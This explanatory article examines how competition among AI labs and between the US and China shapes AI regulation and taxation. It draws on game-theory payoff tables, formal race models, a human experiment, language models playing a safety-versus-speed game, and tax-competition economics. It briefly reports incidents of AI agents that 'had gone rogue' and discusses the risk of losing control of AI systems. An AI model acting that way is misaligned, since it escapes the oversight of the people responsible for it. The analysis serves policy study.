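# How the AI race affects the regulation and taxation of AI firms

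## What an AI race is and how it could affect rules and taxes

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states gain from reaching more capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals. The companies are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The states are mainly the United States and China. Two claims about the race recur in debates over AI policy. One is that it makes politicians unwilling to regulate AI firms or tax them heavily, because they fear that the firms will leave or that the country will lose its lead. The other is that it causes any lab that delays a model to test it to lose ground to labs that do not.

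Neither claim is obvious, because drug companies also race one another to market while following strict safety rules and paying tax. Whether AI is different depends a good deal on what the competitors stand to lose and how easily they can relocate.

### Who competes, and for what

The labs compete for customers, capital and staff. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies. Mawson (2026), in *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line*, reported in June that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, and OpenAI at $852 billion. Anthropic has since gone public, and Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, sees OpenAI in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last). Researchers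 also move between labs. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, both senior at Google, were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week. A better model helps a lab attract customers, investors and researchers, so a lab that releases one a few months late can lose capital and staff as well as sales.

The United States and China are competing in AI for strategic advantage, both military and economic. President Donald Trump has said that this contest will have a winner and a loser and no "second place", according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) described support from both parties at a congressional hearing for keeping the American lead.

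The value of a lead depends on whether the race has an end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the view that it does before criticizing the case for racing. On this view, the first state to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans at every cognitive task, could use it to overpower everyone else. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, consider the case for such an end point speculative. They describe another possibility, a perpetual race to stay ahead, but note that such races tend to leave one firm with an entrenched lead. They add that being second is sometimes an advantage, because the follower can draw on the leader's research and learn more about the market before entering it.

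Countries and US states compete for investment such as data centres and offices, which bring jobs and tax revenue. Trump appealed to this competition in September 2026 when he warned that local opposition would force data centres "to go overseas or other locations". Governments engage in regulatory competition when they set rules partly to attract or keep firms that could go elsewhere, and in tax competition when they use taxes to attract or keep investment and profits. Askell and colleagues thought that national AI rules could set off regulatory competition, because AI companies can generally relocate easily. The effect on taxes depends largely on whether the tax base is mobile, meaning its owner can move it out of the tax's reach. Companies can move software profits to another country on paper, but they can't move a finished data centre and can only build the next one elsewhere.

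### Races to the bottom and to the top

In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their safety standards, rules or taxes because each fears losing ground to rivals that do. Askell and colleagues describe how this can happen among AI labs. One lab spends less on safety and testing to go faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Once all have cut, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their products are riskier. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a rival's sudden breakthrough can have a similar effect when labs respond by cutting short their planned safety evaluations. Governments can undercut one another in the same way by lowering tax rates.

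In a race to the top, competitors raise their standards because customers, staff or large markets reward it. Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to explain their decision to the companies they turned down. A rival that learns it lost a recruit over its safety record has a motive to improve that record.

That kind of reward works only when somebody can see the standard. Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge the safety of a complex model, and much of the harm from a failure may fall on people who never bought it. They think the most plausible reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe products costly for sellers, which has raised the "bottom" to a level the public will accept.

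Voluntary restraint is a limit that firms place on themselves without a law requiring it, like the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding". A common rule binds all competitors at once, by law or by enforceable agreement. A legislature can impose one within its own country, but nobody has that power between countries, so *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats international races to the bottom as much harder to control than domestic ones.

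### The choice facing two labs

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the problem in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose labs A and B must each decide whether to race or to hold back and take time for safety work. The payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to illustrate the reasoning of people who favour racing. A higher number is a better result for that lab.

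| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B holds back, lab A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B's payoffs are the same. So both race and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

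If the reward for racing while the other lab holds back falls from 4 to below 3, say to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same, a lab does better by holding back when its rival holds back (3 against 2) and by racing when its rival races (2 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Holding back together is now stable, but so is racing together, and which outcome the labs reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 2 whatever B does, so A should hold back only if *p* is above two thirds.

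The hasty lab's payoff of 4 could fall if customers avoided its model or a court made it pay for the damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about states, argue that the technology's dangers already lower this payoff, because a catastrophe would harm the winner too. They grant that racing may still make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, as in a stag hunt.

A common rule can go further than this. Suppose any lab that races is certain to be fined 2.5 points. Racing then yields 1.5 against a cautious rival and minus 0.5 against a racing one, so holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the labs no longer need to trust each other. A fine of 1.5 points would only produce a stag hunt. A fine of 0.5 would leave the prisoner's dilemma in place, so a weak common rule may change nothing.

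Askell and colleagues argue more generally that a lab has more reason to hold back when it is more confident that its rival will too, when both labs gain more from mutual caution, when it loses less by holding back alone, when it gains less by racing alone, or when racing together would do both more harm. A close contest weakens several of these reasons, because a lab just behind the leader has the most to gain from a short cut.

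Unlike the players in the table, real labs choose degrees of caution, cannot always see what their rivals are doing, and interact many times. Repeated interaction helps because a lab can respond to what its rival did earlier. For that reason, Askell and colleagues think one-round games make the problem look worse than it is, although very fast progress would bring the real situation closer to a single round. Governments should not want to end every contest with this structure, because some, such as price wars, benefit buyers.

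### The competitiveness objection

Politicians hear similar reasoning about whole countries. The competitiveness objection is the argument that a government should reject a rule or tax because rivals not subject to it will pull ahead. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported a typical version from David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. Sacks argued that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months. The objection has four premises.

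1. The measure costs speed or investment.
2. Rivals do not bear it.
3. The lost ground matters.
4. Voters, donors or the press will blame politicians for losing it.

Any of these can fail. A duty to report test results may be only a small burden on a lab, and some rules redirect innovation without stopping it. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, gives the example of credit cards. After Congress limited cardholders' liability for fraud in 1974, payment networks built one of the first commercial applications of neural networks to detect it. A tax on profits takes money from a firm that is already profitable and doesn't directly delay any model, so if it sets the firm back, it does so through its effect on investment.

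Measures that apply to a market rather than to particular firms also affect rivals that sell there. A country that requires tests of every model sold on its territory burdens foreign and domestic labs alike there, though not elsewhere. Rivals may also face rules of their own, or their progress may depend on progress in the regulating country. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises an argument that Chinese advances follow the American pace closely enough for US regulation to slow both. That argument weakens as Chinese labs come to rely less on American work.

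Whether falling behind matters depends largely on whether the race has a finishing line. If the first state to reach AGI could dominate the rest, a few months might decide the race. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, quotes Senator Ted Cruz on the fear behind this: "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." If there is no finishing line, the loser may catch up, and the harm from a delay looks more like the harm from any other regulation.

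The premise about blame is about politics, and it can be true even if the other three are false. A legislator who privately thinks a bill is harmless may still vote against it if opponents can present it as helping China. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* describes advertisements in which a group funded by Meta called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Conversely, a government may pass a rule that it accepts will shrink its lead, because it expects more blame for an accident than for a smaller lead.

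### What pushes the other way

Accidents are the most direct source of that other blame. Rugaber and colleagues note that the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 followed several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had gone rogue. An accident can also damage the industry that caused it. Navigating AI Risks gives the example of the Fukushima disaster of 2011, after which public anger set back nuclear power in Japan. Voters can punish a government for indulging an industry as well as for restraining it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly attributes the Democratic victories that November to anger over data centres.

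Firms sometimes ask to be regulated. The payoff table shows one reason, since two labs stuck at 2 would both gain from a rule that bound them both and moved them to 3. Askell and colleagues explain Microsoft's call for regulation of facial recognition in roughly this way, since safeguards against misuse may not be profitable for a company when no law requires them. A firm may also have a less admirable motive, such as hoping that a rule will burden smaller rivals more, so a request for regulation is weak evidence of caution.

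### Effects on firms and effects on governments

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI lab said they supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and defended minimal regulation (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Competition can have two effects that people often confuse. It can change what firms do, including how long they test, what they release and which promises they keep. It can also change what governments are willing to do. In this case the labs' leaders said they wanted to slow down together, and the government was reluctant. In the drug industry, by contrast, firms race hard while governments maintain their standards.

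Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. A lab may shorten its tests even if its country's legislators have never considered competition with China. A bill may fail because of its cost, its drafting or ordinary lobbying, even if its opponents cite the race. The effects do interact, however. A common rule could stop a country's labs from undercutting one another on safety, but fear of foreign rivals may keep the government from passing it. Safety would then depend on voluntary restraint, and a lab that holds back alone gets 0 in the table.

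Formal models can show what follows from a set of assumptions about a race, but not whether real labs and governments fit them. Experiments can show how people behave when an investigator changes one feature of a simulated race, though the stakes are far lower than in the real one. Statistical studies can measure how strongly governments and firms have responded to tax and regulatory competition, mostly outside AI. Legislative records show which bills passed or failed and what politicians said about them, which may not reflect their actual motives. Surveys record what voters and experts say they want or expect, but not what they would give up to get it. Case histories of other industries can show that restraint under competition is possible, or how it failed, but a handful of cases cannot establish how often either happens.

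## Models of racing and experiments that test them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, allows for more than two competitors and includes what they know about one another, both of which the payoff table for two labs leaves out. Economists and political scientists have since built models in which competitors watch each other, share discoveries or slow down together. The results conflict. In some models a shared danger makes firms hold back without any law, and in others it has no effect on their timing.

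### Teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong and colleagues model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

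If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a tiny cut in a team's safety level *s* raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by the size of the cut if the team wins, and each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The gain equals the loss when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, with µ still at 1, two teams choose complete safety.

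More knowledge makes this race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut safety enough to deter the runner-up, and it has to cut more when the runner-up is close. For two teams with µ and *e* at 1, the formula then gives a 67% chance of disaster. Adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are public, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, so if capability counts for much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely.

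Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied the same question for states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn their rivals' capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. On balance, public information is less risky than private information in their model. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can produce the same ranking when enmity is low. With two teams, µ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. The case for making labs disclose their progress therefore depends partly on how much each lab wants the others to lose.

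### Rival states and shared technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, the trailing state does not gamble on a risky version unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is close enough to have a chance, it takes the gamble. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the trailing state no longer needs to gamble to win. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a close race is always more dangerous.

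Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can backfire. A state that was holding back from the most powerful version may deploy it once it becomes somewhat safer, which offsets some or all of the improvement. Each further improvement reduces the total risk only once the technology is above a certain level of safety.

Stafford and Trager (2022) explain in *The IAEA Solution* why a government that leads such a race can't easily pay its rival to stop. A rival that receives a lump sum can keep it and go on racing. A rival offered regular payments refuses the deal because it foresees that the leader will have no reason to go on paying once it is so far ahead that the rival can no longer threaten to catch up.

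Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the rival close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build them but only nine have, although alliances with nuclear powers also help to explain why so few have done so. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two is moderate, because a leader that is far ahead doesn't need a deal and a rival that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to accept one.

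### Three labs, one prize and a shared hazard

The models so far show whether various changes raise or lower the risk, but not by how much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on a race between three frontier labs. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. At full speed, it uses 50% of that power for capability research and 5% for safety. The period then lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI system.

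A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value, and one also wins a prize three times that size, which represents commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab with a one-year lead over both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

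Delay helps in this model because safety researchers keep learning, so labs know more about how to control each level of capability when they reach it. Gan measures the benefit as how much an extra month reduces the cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. A month of delay "worth" 1% lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

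The labs also discount future profits by 3% a year, so each month of delay costs them 0.25% of the value of those profits. Suppose that a month's delay by all three labs would reduce the hazard by 0.6%. Together they would accept the delay, because 0.6 is more than 0.25. But a lab that waits alone reduces only the hazard from its own work, which is a third of the total, so the hazard falls by just 0.2%. The lab still loses the full 0.25%, so it doesn't wait. It would wait alone only if a joint delay reduced the hazard by at least 0.75%, since a third of that is 0.25%. A lab that counts only its own third of the hazard therefore acts as if it valued speed three times as much.

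The prize raises this hurdle much further. Each month of head start adds about 7.5% to a lab's odds against a rival. Rivals would otherwise win two times in three, and the prize is half of the total value at stake, so a month gained is worth 7.5% × 2/3 × 1/2, or 2.5%, to the lab. Discounting adds 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%. Because the lab still counts only a third of the hazard, it will wait another month only if the benefit is three times that total, about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the prize no longer affects the calculation, because one of the three labs will win it however fast they all go.

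| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
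| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. The work still finishes in under six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it supports more and more research.

Requiring every lab to give a quarter of its computing to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety requirement lowers the chance to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

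Voluntary restraint by one lab also achieves little. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. A joint pledge would not hold, because each lab would gain by going faster than the agreed pace.

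Complete openness would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule, even if nothing limited their speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance the others' models and add to the hazard from all of them, so a lab would weigh the full danger of its work against the full benefit. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

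Gan does not discuss taxes, but the payoff formula implies that taxing a lab's basic value and the prize at the same rate would leave the best speed unchanged, because it would shrink every outcome in proportion. A tax on the prize alone would slow the race. One of Gan's checks reduces the prize from three times a lab's basic value to the same size as that value, as a two-thirds tax on the prize would. Capability research then falls from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. The formula leaves out any effect of taxes on how much money labs can raise for computing power or where they locate.

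### What Gan's figures rest on

Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to spend 50% of their computing on capability research, and did not measure how much a head start is worth to a real lab. The 18-month race is therefore an assumption, and only the comparison with a common rule is a result. The finding that the prize causes most of the racing also depends on the assumed speed. At that speed, a month of delay is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the shared hazard account for 0.75 percentage points of this, and Gan attributes the rest to the prize. The prize's importance also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it when the labs already count all the hazard that their own research adds closes only 39% of the gap.

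The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments too. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then reduces that chance to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of the prize reproduces the assumed race, because the labs would go faster than the assumed pace even with no prize to win.

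The case for slowing down also depends on safety researchers making good use of the time. If they learned nothing during a delay, waiting would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

The labs' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers. When the labs must spend a quarter of their computing on safety, they use the other three quarters for capability research and serve no customers. Real labs need customer revenue to pay for computing, which might limit how far they could offset a safety rule by racing harder. The common rule in the table is the best one for the labs. Gan leaves out the losses a catastrophe would inflict on everyone else, which would favour more caution, and the benefits the public would miss during four extra years of waiting, which would favour less.

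### Can competitors slow down without a rule?

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep to it. They cannot watch a rival and respond when it speeds up, so it is unsurprising that a pledge between them fails. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. It examines when they would choose pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

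In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm goes beyond the level that this knowledge makes safe, and only then, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

Pacing has a price, because profits grow more slowly. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and that safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. Keeping pace with it halves the growth in profits, so the firms do better by pacing together only if racing carries a hazard of more than 5% a year. Whether each will actually do so depends on how strong the danger is:

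- If the hazard is low, the firms race.
- If it is moderate, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other, as in the stag hunt.
- If it is high, they pace and racing is no longer stable.

Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Self-interest can be enough to make a firm pace itself, because the danger comes from whichever firm is ahead. A leader that pauses lowers the risk to its own profits, and its rival cannot raise that risk again until it catches up.

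Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its most capable models for a while before releasing them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safer when they knew less about each other's capabilities, but their teams choose only once. Such teams can use this knowledge only to judge how much safety they must give up to win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to respond when a rival stops pacing.

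*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker. It models the contest as a race to move first, in which the cost of a shared catastrophe does not affect when rivals choose to move. If a lab expects its rival to go ahead anyway, and would suffer equally from a disaster that either of them caused, waiting does not protect it, so its timing depends only on the advantage of being first. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is about whether one competitor's delay makes a disaster less likely. It probably would if that competitor were well ahead of everyone else. It would do much less if several labs were about level, as the leading ones are now, and Fudenberg and Koh's results are for two firms.

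### When a rule helps and when it hurts

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found that regulating a race can be useful, pointless or harmful. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. In their model, developers can follow safety procedures or ignore them. Those who ignore them move faster by a factor *s*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

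In a short race, the prize matters far more than income along the way. If every developer ignores safety, the prize arrives *s* times as fast but survives only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. An individual developer is more tempted to ignore safety. If it is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, a safe developer gets a quarter of the prize on average, because it shares the prize with a safe rival and loses to an unsafe one. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one, so it averages three quarters, or three times as much, before allowing for speed and setbacks. Safe behaviour therefore spreads by itself only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

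For developers who gain 50% in speed by ignoring safety, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, a rule helps because everyone would be better off with safety but competition pushes developers to ignore it. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make developers careful, and a rule changes nothing. Below 33%, a rule reduces welfare by slowing down work whose rewards outweigh its risks. In long races, where income along the way counts for more than the final prize, careful developers tend to do better without regulation, and under some conditions more risk-taking would raise welfare.

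"Welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues checked that the results hold when a setback also harms the other racers, but they did not count the public's losses. Including those losses would make rules worthwhile at lower risk. A legislator using the thresholds would also need to know *p*, and the estimates that Gan cites for AI catastrophe alone range from 5% to 75%.

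A government could also try to change how many firms compete. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments by firms and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

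Gan reaches a similar result with a model in which each additional lab brings its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed supply. Total risk rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated. This agreement makes the result somewhat more credible because the assumptions differ so much. A policy of encouraging new competitors, which normally benefits customers, could therefore make this race more dangerous.

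### People in a simulated race

All these results depend on assumptions about how competitors behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people play such a game for points. They analysed data from 338 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology.

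In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. An unsafe choice also immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe choice earned 1.0 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players could not plan a sprint at the end. The player ahead when the race ended won 100 points, and the players split the points if they tied.

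The winner could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of one was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who always chose safe would average 59 points each over a typical race of nine rounds. Two who always chose unsafe would average 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

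Fernández Domingos and Han had announced two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. They expected people to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected a separate test of each person's appetite for risk to predict how that person played, but it did not. The first result also fits the formal models poorly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that an evolutionary model of this game, at its main settings, predicts 98% unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the model closer to what people did only by adding a lot of random behaviour.

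They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants imitated their rivals. When the race was level and a participant had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were 80 to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to choose unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the full analysis, the effect is just statistically significant after two safe choices (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the participant's first-round choice is left out (p = 0.113). The effect also depends on the participant's last move. After an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their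 predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

A more basic limit is that the experiment does not measure the effect of competition. It varied the danger, but every participant had a rival and a prize to win, so there is no group without competition to compare them with. The risk also fell on the player who took it, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to other people. Unlike AI firms, participants playing for points on a website had no shareholders to answer to, no staff who might resign and no reputation to lose.

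### The same game with language models

Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves were different. Pham and colleagues also sorted all the races into 11 common patterns of play, and found that human play covered all 11 while each model's play mostly fell into a few.

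The effect of position was also unstable. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, much as the human study would suggest. When the instructions described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

The models may not always have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most closely on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are therefore poor evidence of how human executives would act. They are more informative about the models, since a company that asked one of them about safety decisions might get quite different advice depending on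 which model it chose and how it described the situation.

### Why none of this shows what legislators do

The models contain no legislators. Gan compares a race with a common rule but does not ask who would pass the rule or what they would give up by doing so. Han and colleagues represent regulation as a fixed chance that an unsafe developer is caught and loses its payoff for that round. Stafford and Trager include governments, but they treat each country as a single player with one set of aims, which leaves out parliaments and corporate lobbying. Participants in the experiment could not propose a rule, vote on one or move to a place without one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the interaction between firms, users and regulators as a subject for future research.

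A modeller could add a legislator who weighs the danger of an accident against the loss of investment and of a national lead. But the result would depend on how much weight the legislator gave to each, and on how many firms would leave. Supporters and opponents of the competitiveness objection disagree on these points, and settling them takes evidence of what governments and companies have done when rules or taxes changed.

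## Tax competition between governments

Economists have better data on taxes than on AI races, because countries publish their tax rates and change them fairly often. Most of the tax data covers factories and the profits of multinational companies, and much of it is older than today's AI labs. It is still directly relevant to the competitiveness objection, which depends on how much investment a tax drives away and whether rivals charge the same tax.

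### Why a government may tax mobile capital too little

The standard model of tax competition comes from *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986). In the model, a country consists of many identical districts that share a fixed total amount of capital, such as machinery. Owners can move capital freely, so it earns the same return after tax everywhere. Each district's government pays for public services with a tax *T* on every unit of the district's capital *K*, because it cannot raise enough from a flat charge on residents. Each government assumes that the others will not change their taxes.

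When a district with *K* units of capital slightly raises *T*, its tax on each unit, residents give up *K* dollars in private income per dollar of the increase. The district would collect that same amount if all the capital stayed, but if φ units leave per dollar of the increase, it loses the tax they paid and collects only *K* − *T*φ more. It therefore stops raising the tax when the last dollar of services is worth 1/(1 − *T*φ/*K*) dollars to residents. The fraction *T*φ/*K* is the percentage of capital that leaves when the tax rises by 1%. If it is 0.25, the last dollar of services must be worth $1.33, so residents go without services that would be worth $1.20 for every dollar spent.

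If every district raises its tax at once, owners of capital gain nothing by moving it, so they leave it in place and bear the tax through a lower return. The districts are therefore giving up worthwhile services to prevent a loss that would not happen if they all raised their taxes together, much like the two labs that both race in the payoff table.

This result assumes that governments spend money well. If a government wastes what it raises, competition that holds its taxes down may help residents. The result also assumes that the total amount of capital is fixed, but people might invest less if they could not escape the tax. Some services, such as roads, attract the companies that pay for them. Zodrow and Mieszkowski examined services to business separately and still found that districts provide too little of them if a tax on capital is the districts' only source of money.

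### How high a rate can go

Mobility limits how much revenue a tax can raise. Suppose that a tax base of size *B* shrinks to *B*·exp(−ε*t*) when the tax rate is *t*. The number ε measures mobility. If ε is 2, each extra percentage point of tax drives away about 2% of the remaining base. Revenue is *tB*·exp(−ε*t*), and its slope is *B*·exp(−ε*t*)·(1 − ε*t*), so revenue rises until *t* reaches 1/ε and then falls. The peak is at a rate of 50% when ε is 2 and 25% when ε is 4. About 63% of the base has left at either peak, so the more mobile base, taxed at half the rate, yields half as much revenue, about 9% of *B* instead of 18%.

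A sensible government would set its rate well below the one that raises the most revenue. When ε is 4, a 15% rate raises nine tenths as much revenue as the peak rate of 25%, and drives away 45% of the base instead of 63%. ε is lower if neighbouring countries charge the same tax, because there are fewer places to escape it.

A government can tax a company's profits at a higher rate if the company would earn less elsewhere, perhaps because electricity is cheaper where it is now or because its researchers refuse to move. Suppose a company makes $100 million a year in one country and would make $80 million in another, where the tax rate is 15%. It would keep $68 million after moving, so it stays as long as the first country's rate is below 32%. If it could make the full $100 million in either country, it would leave at any rate above 15%.

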